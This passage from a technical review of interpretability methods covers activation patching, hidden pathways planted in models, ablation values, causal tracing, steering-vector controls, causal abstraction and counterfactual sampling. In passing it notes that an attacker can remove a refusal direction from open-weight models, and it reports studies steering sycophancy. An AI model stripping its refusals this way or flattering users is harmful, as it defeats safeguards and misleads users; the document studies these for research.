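To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS:

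total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from a natural target.

The natural target is the average of ordinary activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce. The distance term combines the squared distance and the angle between the patched activation and this target, and ε sets the term's weight. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, training on a modified penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases, and the directions learned with the modified penalty worked better on classes left out of training.

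The penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence, so a patch could move closer to its target and still use a hidden pathway. The target itself can also be unusual, as the average of the two A activations was.

### Testing detectors with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including some on unmodified models for comparison. One task was to continue phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

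Each planted unit computes

max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later feed-forward block, u is a direction and b is slightly more than the highest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore zero on every prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. It becomes active only when an intervention pushes x further along u than any prompt does. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the planted units on and off. If a successful intervention failed with the units off, they counted it as a *wrong-mechanism success*.

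They varied what the planted units did when active:

- write directly to the model's output
- drive one existing neuron
- drive 64 existing neurons
- drive 128 existing neurons, but keep each within its normal range

The first three can push individual neurons to values they never normally take. With the fourth, only the combination of values is unusual.

To detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen examined the rest of the network rather than measuring how far the patched activation is from ordinary ones, as many researchers would. For every later neuron, they recorded its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. In a variant, they first moved the later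 activations towards similar ordinary ones.

Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Method | Unusual values in single neurons | Unusual combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding neurons within their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
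| The same, after moving towards ordinary activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary activations was near or below chance at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task it was below chance for every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be the ones closer to ordinary activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking intervention can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. Other measures of divergence did better in some cases and worse in others.

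A common safeguard is to compare interventions that move a model's activations about equally far from normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at one token position changed the confidence that Google's Gemma 3 stated in its answers. Interventions at the next position moved the activations about as far from normal but had a very different effect. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the first of these positions, although five different kinds of intervention gave similar results.

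Holding neurons within their normal ranges worked well when single neurons took unusual values, but this success was partly guaranteed. A unit that writes directly to the output has a normal range of zero, so the method switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen identified wrong-mechanism successes. They treat the first three types of pathway as a sanity check and the fourth as the real test. Results on the fourth were mixed, and none of their methods was reliably better than chance for Qwen on the pronoun task, which they regard as unsolved.

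### Why optimisation finds hidden pathways

DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answer, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the normal mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with one of the first three types of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted units. On the verb task, at most 7% did in GPT-2, where DAS mostly used the model's own mechanism, but 17% to 76% did in the larger models.

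In another test, a restricted version of DAS could not use the 32 directions in which the activations varied most or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the genuine signal, any success must come from elsewhere. On the pronoun task, the restricted version still succeeded 8% to 26% of the time, mostly through planted units. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model normally uses the direction DAS has found.

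On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted units from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective for restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted units.

### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied their method to the unmodified models. They flagged a success if holding later neurons within their ranges removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. For standard interventions, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any combination of model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one DAS had already found,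 and they flagged none of these successes. The genuine signal may extend beyond the excluded directions.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four directions of greatest variation excluded, Liu and Chen flagged about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the verb task (49 of 154 and 47 of 155) and 12% to 14% on the pronoun task. All the flagged successes came from patches at the final token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because, without planted units, nobody can confirm which mechanism was responsible. Holding neurons within their ranges may also trigger self-repair, which would distort the measurement.

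The low figures for the other models are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons took unusual values, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The method also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads. Finally, Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer problems than inside a feed-forward block.

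### What to put in place of a component

Ablation raises the same problem, because the researcher has to replace the component's output with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which the replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later layers need. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

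In an invented example, a component outputs 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. The later layers square this number, so the model's normal outputs are 1 and 9. The loss below is the average squared difference from the normal output.

| Replacement | Value | Loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | 2 | 17 | What happens if its output is always the average? |
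| Resampled | 1 or 3, at random | 32 | What happens if its output comes from an unrelated prompt? |
| Optimal | 2.24 | 16 | How well can the rest of the model do without information from it about the prompt? |

*Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that minimises the loss. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can achieve a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it mixes. In the example, losing the information accounts for 16 points of the loss under zero ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 25.

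The differences can be just as large in a real model. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 18% of the loss from resampling. Most of the loss measured with the other three methods may therefore come from the replacement values rather than the component's absence. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to patching in activations from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

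*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value in a model, so it repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later layers may depend on that vector, and zero ablation removes it along with whatever varies between prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and resampling keep what is common to all the prompts. This helps isolate a narrow task, but the result depends on the choice of prompts. If every prompt asks about France, replacing a head's output with its average over those prompts won't remove the information that the topic is France.

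Resampling inserts an output that the component does produce, but that output may conflict with the rest of the activations, as in the disc. A mean or an optimal constant may be a value the component never produces, like 2 and 2.24 in the example. Optimal ablation also searches for the constant that does the least damage, so it could in principle find one that works through a hidden pathway, as DAS does.

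The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too high. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zero, the mean or the output from a matched prompt. The value did matter in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) when single heads were ablated to find GPT-2's backup heads. That method scored 0.60 with zero and 0.75 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance. A method that accounts for the interaction between heads scored 0.94 to 0.97 with any of four replacements, so changing the method improved the score more than changing the value from zero to the mean.

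### Findings about the altered model

An off-distribution intervention can still establish a causal effect, because the researcher runs the same model on the same prompts with and without the change, so any difference in the output is an effect of that change. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in the target language, and necessary if suppressing them worsens reasoning in the language they came from. It limits both terms to the interventions and prompts that the researchers tested.

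Such a finding is enough when people will use the altered model. If a company plans to add a steering vector to its chatbot to prevent harmful answers, it needs to know whether the vector works, and it doesn't matter if the vector works through a hidden pathway instead of the normal one. The same is true of an attacker who removes a refusal direction from a model with public weights. But the company should test the chatbot in many contexts, since a behavioural change might stay dormant until after release.

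The finding can't explain why the original model refuses a request without evidence that the same process occurs on ordinary prompts. It is evidence against the explanation if the effect disappears when later neurons stay within their normal ranges. Refusal on prompts that naturally produce a similar activation supports the explanation, although those prompts may differ in other ways. A random direction of the same length is a useful control for general disruption, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway that only the chosen direction activates.

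## Whether an effect shows where or how a concept is represented

Even when an intervention works through the model's normal pathways, researchers can read too much into it. They may draw any of these conclusions:

- editing this part of the model changes the behaviour
- the model stores the concept in this part
- this direction is the model's representation of the concept

A successful edit establishes that editing changes the behaviour. It doesn't establish where the model stores the concept or which direction represents it.

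Suppose a model judges statements by adding up the outputs of three heads, and answers "true" if the total is above zero. Head A outputs +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while B and C always output 0. A researcher can get either answer to any statement by setting B's output to +2 or −2. This works because the model adds B's output to the total, even though B carries no information about truth.

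Similarly, adding a direction to an activation can change the model's answer even if that direction doesn't match how the activation varies with the concept. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, p and q, and the answer depends only on their sum. On ordinary statements, p varies with truth and q is constant. Adding (1, 0) has the same effect on the answer as adding (0, 1), because both raise the sum by 1. But the two directions are perpendicular, and only (1, 0) matches how the activation varies with truth.

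### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the run without noise into the noisy run, usually from several neighbouring layers at one token position, and measures how much of the probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.462, the copied activations have restored half of what the noise removed.

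Meng and colleagues found that the average effect was largest in fairly early feed-forward blocks. They therefore edited these blocks with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in another city. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the blocks store the facts.

Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME edits a fact most successfully in the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large, as it should if tracing shows where to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing identified layers outside the range that Meng and colleagues had edited. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%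 of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages make tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also found no useful relationship when they used other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They then tried an edit that resembles tracing more closely, in which the model learns to give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted the success of these edits to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

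Tracing is a form of denoising, so it finds activations that can restore the old answer. Such an activation may only pass on what earlier components computed, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. Editing finds places where a researcher can insert a new answer, and a strong enough new signal may override the old fact wherever the model stores it. So the results show that a successful edit can't confirm that tracing has found where a fact is stored, but they don't show that tracing is wrong.

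### Edits at random locations

An obvious control is to make the same edit elsewhere in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study's method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's activations by the average difference between its activations on the two kinds of answer. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative.

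Wang and Veitch first made the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. It worked much less well than at the selected heads and often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to support the selection. But the average difference may be a poor edit for some heads, particularly those whose probes did badly. So they looked for the best edit at each set of heads by training it to make truthful answers more probable and untruthful ones less so.

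Training an edit on the selected heads worked about as well as training one across all the heads, but training on the random sets often worked just as well. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, five matched the edit to the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers and not what the model writes.

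Wang and Veitch's trained edits add a vector only at the chosen heads, but they multiply it by a strength computed from the outputs of the layer's other heads as well. A single-head edit could therefore detect something about the question from other heads and use the chosen head only to pass it on, as a researcher could use head B in the example above. This makes the success of random heads less surprising, and it means that a successful edit reveals little about the head it writes to.

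The results don't show that truthfulness is spread evenly over the model, because a trained edit can create an effect that the head never has in ordinary use. The simpler edit uses an average difference computed from the head's own activations, so the selected heads' advantage with that edit may still be evidence of where truthfulness is represented. However, the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the edit.

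How much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants more truthful answers can use any head that works. Someone who wants to detect lies by monitoring a few heads needs those heads to be necessary, or at least hard for the model to bypass. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a location contains a concept if intervening there works no better than intervening at a random location.

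### Directions with the same effect

A steering vector usually comes from one layer, so the question of location is partly settled in advance, but the question of which direction matters remains. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one direction. For a small change to an activation h, the logits o are approximately

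o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes. If some direction v₀ has no effect on any logit, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives a vector with the same effect. In the example with p and q, where the sum is the only output, J is (1, 1) and v₀ is (−1, 1). Adding v₀ to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which has the same effect on the sum.

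The algebra is correct, but it applies only if such a v₀ exists. Llama 3.1 8B has many more logits than numbers in each activation, so every direction could in principle affect the logits. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must have no effect on the logits for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ineffective directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama they found variation in only about 60 directions. However, if each prompt supplies one activation, the activations can't vary in more than 199 directions in any model. A direction in which activations never vary can also still affect the output if someone changes it, like the dormant coordinate in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions without variation are the same as the directions without effect.

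They also tested steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added a random perpendicular direction to each vector and used classifiers to score the texts produced with the original and altered vectors. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers often treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. In another test, two vectors for sentiment in Llama had similar effects even though they pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. The two vectors may be interchangeable, or neither may have affected the sentiment score much.

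Adding the perpendicular direction did, however, change the logits. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular direction moved them by another 40.9. Across both models and all five traits, the second distance was between 54% and 105% of the first, whereas it would have been close to zero if the perpendicular direction had no effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. Adding the perpendicular direction moved them only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as that replacement did, but geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with it moves the activation by about √2 times the length of v, while adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moves it by the length of v,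 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73, so only Llama's lower ratios suggest an effect beyond geometry.

On one set of prompts, the classifier scores for truthfulness and agreeableness also differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' high variance, but high variance would normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

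These experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the algebra does. Different directions can have similar effects on a coarse score such as politeness while changing the model's word probabilities a good deal. Measuring more of the output can rule out some of the alternatives, but not directions that have the same effect on every output. Choosing between those requires evidence about how the activations vary in ordinary use.

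### Features of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because the researcher chooses how many features they can learn. Suppose a model's activation is (3, 1) for texts about cats and (3, −1) for texts about dogs. An autoencoder with one feature will reconstruct these activations best with the direction (1, 0), which is active for both and which a person might label "pets". An autoencoder with two features can reconstruct both perfectly with a "cat" feature and a "dog" feature, leaving no feature for pets. Both autoencoders describe the same network, and adding any of the three directions to its activations might change what the model writes.

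Training shows that these features reconstruct the activations well using only a few at a time. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the features are the only such set, or that they match the units in which the model computes. Training doesn't show either of those things, and neither does a written description that predicts when a feature is active. Intervening on a feature doesn't show them either. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on a test of targeted edits.

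### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can require more evidence than a change in one behaviour. *Causal abstraction* compares a network with a simple algorithm that might explain it. The algorithm matches the network if there is a mapping between their states under which interventions on both have corresponding effects.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For the items A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. If someone copies that result into the algorithm's run on A, A, B, C, the algorithm has "no match" for both pairs and its answer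 changes to "yes".

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researcher looks for the part of an activation that holds the left pair's result, copies it from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network's answer also becomes "yes". The part can be a set of neurons, but the researcher can also first rewrite the activation as a new list of numbers, using an invertible function called the *alignment map*. The researcher then replaces some of these numbers with those from the second run and converts the list back. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, and researchers can score any other map by the same interchange intervention accuracy.

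*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions even if the mapping between them doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To show this, the mapping must also assign each of those variables its own separate block of the network's variables.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the alignment map, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

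- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- the activation at each layer differs for every input
- every possible answer has some activation at each layer that produces it
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

The assumptions suggest why this is possible. Since each activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm on it, and write the algorithm's variables into the new list. After a swap, the list may be one that no ordinary input produces. The map can convert such a list into any activation, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only turns that activation into an answer.

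Sutter and colleagues trained maps that could match a network to an algorithm almost perfectly, even when the network couldn't solve the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. A flexible nonlinear map reached almost perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

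The map had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data, so it had partly memorised the names. On the task with four items, even the flexible maps scored only about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the rest at the end. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger map would have succeeded. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

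### What justifies a linear map?

The natural response is to restrict the map, for instance to a linear one. A linear map can rotate an activation but can't look up inputs in a table, so it can fail, which makes its success informative. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. On the four-item task, a linear map did well in the first layers of a small network and much worse in the third, while a nonlinear map did well in all of them.

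These results fit the idea that networks store concepts as directions, but a researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed this and can't present it as a finding. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the linear results but can't justify this formally. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have contributed something the network lacked.

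*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But most researchers had searched with linear methods, so this is weak evidence that there are none. The paper also describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly nonlinear.

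Linear maps can mislead as well. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues criticised was linear. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the algorithm. In one of its tasks, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotation were too rigid for some tasks, but more flexible linear maps were more likely to find these false pathways.

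The transformer architecture gives a better reason to use linear maps. After the normalising step, attention heads and neurons begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so if a linear map can extract a variable, the next component can too, in a single step. If only an eight-layer map can extract it, the map may be doing computation that the model never does. This supports using linear maps for claims about what the next component can extract, but a variable may still be present when a linear map fails, because several neurons together could still compute it.

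Researchers can compare any map's accuracy with that of maps found by the same search on randomised copies of the network, as with probes. They can also test the map on new examples.

### Control directions for steering

Most steering studies make a less ambitious claim than causal abstraction does. They say that a vector changes a behaviour because it captures a particular concept, and not because any large change to the activations would have done the same. Researchers use three main controls to support this:

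| Control | What it keeps the same | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The size of the change | Any change of this size would work |
| Shuffled labels | The examples and the calculation | The labels don't matter |
| Random direction with equal disruption | The change in outputs on unrelated prompts | Disrupting the model this much would work |

In the third control, the researcher adjusts a random vector's strength until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This control is stricter than the first because two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

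Shuffling the labels is harder to interpret. Most steering vectors are averages of the differences from many pairs of examples. To shuffle, the researcher flips a coin for each pair and reverses the difference on tails, then averages again and rescales the result to the original length. Suppose there are three pairs and the difference is (1, 0) each time. The shuffled average is 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1 times (1, 0), so after rescaling it is always the steering vector or its opposite. Half of the shuffled vectors then work as well as the original, however genuine the original effect is.

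Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found a milder form of this in Qwen3-14B. They tested a vector that makes the model less likely to agree with users who are wrong, and compared it with three kinds of control directions, 320 of each, all matched for disruption. One kind was random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most. The steering vector had an effect of 4.23, measured as a difference between logits.

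| Control directions | Effect that 5% exceeded | Number that beat the vector | Cosine with the vector of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The vector's average effect passed the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance against the first two kinds of control, but not against the shuffled ones. The four shuffled directions with larger effects all had cosines above 0.8 with the vector, so they were nearly the same vector. Failing this test is therefore poor evidence that the labels don't matter. Using more pairs won't necessarily help, because the typical size of the cosine depends mainly on how much of each difference lies along the average, not on the number of pairs. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result.

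Comparing a steering vector with random directions is also a limited test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the vector, so the comparison doesn't test directions somewhat closer to it. Directions whose cosine similarity to the vector was about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Random directions averaged 26%, but they would have averaged close to zero if the effect were proportional to cosine similarity. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

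None of these controls tests whether the researcher has named the concept correctly. Luo and colleagues applied vectors of this kind to new questions in Qwen and a DeepSeek model, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They scored the answers in two ways, which made four tests. The vectors improved the score for wrong users in all four, but in three they also lowered the score when the user was right. In those three, the vectors seem to have increased disagreement in general more than accuracy, which testing only wrong users would not have revealed.

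Steering can pass all three controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) reports on 109 interventions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, covering seven behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On average, steering moved the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while each kind of control had an average effect of less than half a point. Raj also compared each intervention with 20 control directions of each kind. The steering vector's effect exceeded the estimated 97.5th percentile of the controls' effects in 96% of cases for random directions, 84% for directions matched for disruption and 72% for shuffled labels.

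For shuffled labels, the 72% is more informative than the average effect. A shuffled direction is as likely to point along the steering vector as against it, so the average should be near zero even if many individual directions work well. The corresponding figure in Llama 3.1 8B was only 53%. These results are still good evidence that the labels usually matter, but Raj says explicitly that they don't make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

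Results on free text are another reason for caution. The steering vectors came from multiple-choice questions, where adding a vector raised a behaviour and subtracting it lowered it. When the models wrote open-ended answers, this held for sycophancy but not for hallucination. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whether the vector was added or subtracted. Subtracting a direction that represented hallucination in general should have lowered the score.

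Random directions can also change the behaviour of interest. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relationships between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction while the model wrote 100 stories under each condition. The table shows the change in the share of such events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths.

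| Direction | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction added | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Probe direction subtracted | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction added | −6.6 | −7.8 |

About a quarter of the reduction from subtracting the probe direction could therefore be a side effect of disturbing the model. Adding the direction may have a larger effect than the measured increase, because any such side effect would have lowered the share. Compared with the random direction, the probe direction still moved the share 18 to 34 points the intended way. But Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one random direction, and a second might have raised the share or left it unchanged. With a few dozen, they could have estimated how much an arbitrary change of that size usually affects the stories.

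## Counterfactual claims about a single output

Even if removing a sentence from a chat model's instructions lowers refusals by 20 percentage points on average, the model might still have refused a particular request without that sentence. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) also distinguishes claims about a population from claims about an individual case.

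Say the model refuses 60 of 100 requests with the sentence and 40 without it. At least two patterns fit these rates:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused either way | 40 | 10 |
| Refused only with the sentence | 20 | 50 |
| Refused only without the sentence | 0 | 30 |
| Complied either way | 40 | 10 |

For a randomly chosen request among the 60 refused, the chance that the model would have complied without the sentence is 20/60 (33%) in pattern A and 50/60 (83%) in pattern B. The two refusal rates alone are consistent with any value from 33% to 100%.

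*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) discusses this quantity, the *probability of necessity*, for patients who received a drug. It has a single value if the treatment never works in the opposite direction, an assumption called *monotonicity*. Here, monotonicity would mean that removing the sentence never turns compliance into refusal, which leaves only pattern A. Nobody can test the assumption on patients, because we never see both outcomes for the same person.

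### Can a rerun settle the question?

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable "without controlled supervision", by which they seem to mean data in which known factors vary in known ways. They rely on Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions of this case from what happened.
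2. *Action*: change the variable in question.
3. *Prediction*: work out the result under the same background conditions.

In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They say that activation patching performs only the second of the three steps needed to answer this, and that the other two require a structural model, which patching doesn't supply.

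One could object that a language model is already a fully specified causal model. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) notes that researchers can almost never observe such a model. But anyone with a network's weights has all its equations, and the prompt determines every activation.

For the Eiffel Tower question, the objection succeeds. If the software always chooses the most probable token, the prompt is the only background condition, and it is on record. A researcher can run the prompt again, replace the vector at layer 5 and the final position, and let the later layers finish. If the model now answers "Rome", it would have answered "Rome" in the original run with that replacement. Rerunning each of the 100 requests in this way would show whether pattern A or pattern B is right. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching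 coincides with a counterfactual as open.

The researcher still has to say what stays fixed, because "what if this neuron had been inactive?" has two answers even when every equation in the network is known. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, carries out all three steps on small networks that sort points into quadrants. To avoid off-distribution states, Bleher changes the input until the neuron is inactive, instead of setting the neuron to zero, and runs the unchanged network on the new input. Setting a neuron to zero can only affect later neurons, but changing the input affects every layer, so Bleher's method finds links from later neurons back to earlier ones.

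### Where a rerun falls short

The difficulty grows when the question is about a concept. Suppose someone asks whether the model would have complied if it had not represented the request as harmful. A researcher removes a harmfulness direction from the activations, and the model complies. When the researcher instead replaces the component along that direction with its average, the model still refuses. Each result correctly shows what that edit would have done to this output, but neither answers the original question without evidence about which edit matches "not representing the request as harmful". Joshi and colleagues are right that access to the weights isn't enough to answer this kind of question.

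Hidden state can also make a later rerun differ from the original in much more than the deleted sentence. A chat assistant may search the web, read files or remember earlier conversations, and its provider may update the model without notice. Replaying saved search results helps, but only while the assistant makes the same searches. If deleting the sentence leads it to search for something else, there is no saved result to replay.

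Most chat models sample their text, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. The 100 requests in the table could also be 100 random draws for a single request. Rerunning the model with new draws gives the refusal rates with and without the sentence, but it doesn't show what the draw behind one particular refusal would have produced without the sentence.

### Holding the random draw fixed

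*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. Suppose we want to know how the answer would have continued if the model had said "purple". Generating a new continuation after "purple" gives different text, but so does generating a new continuation after "blue". Comparing the original answer with the "purple" one therefore mixes the effect of the word with the effect of new random draws.

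The solution is to separate the model's probabilities, which depend on the text, from the random draw, which doesn't have to. The *Gumbel-max trick* does this as follows:

1. The model computes the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. The software draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, by computing −ln(−ln u) for a random u between 0 and 1.
3. It adds the two numbers for each token and chooses the token with the highest total.

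Each token is then selected with exactly its assigned probability. To find the counterfactual, the researcher changes the text, recomputes the probabilities and adds the same random numbers as before.

Suppose a model can begin its answer with "Sorry", "Sure" or "Well". These words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the prompt includes a certain sentence, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 when it doesn't.

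| Token | Random number | Total with the sentence | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.60 | −0.69 + 0.60 = **−0.09** | −1.20 + 0.60 = −0.60 |
| Sure | 0.90 | −1.20 + 0.90 = −0.30 | −0.69 + 0.90 = **0.21** |
| Well | 0.20 | −1.61 + 0.20 = −1.41 | −1.61 + 0.20 = −1.41 |

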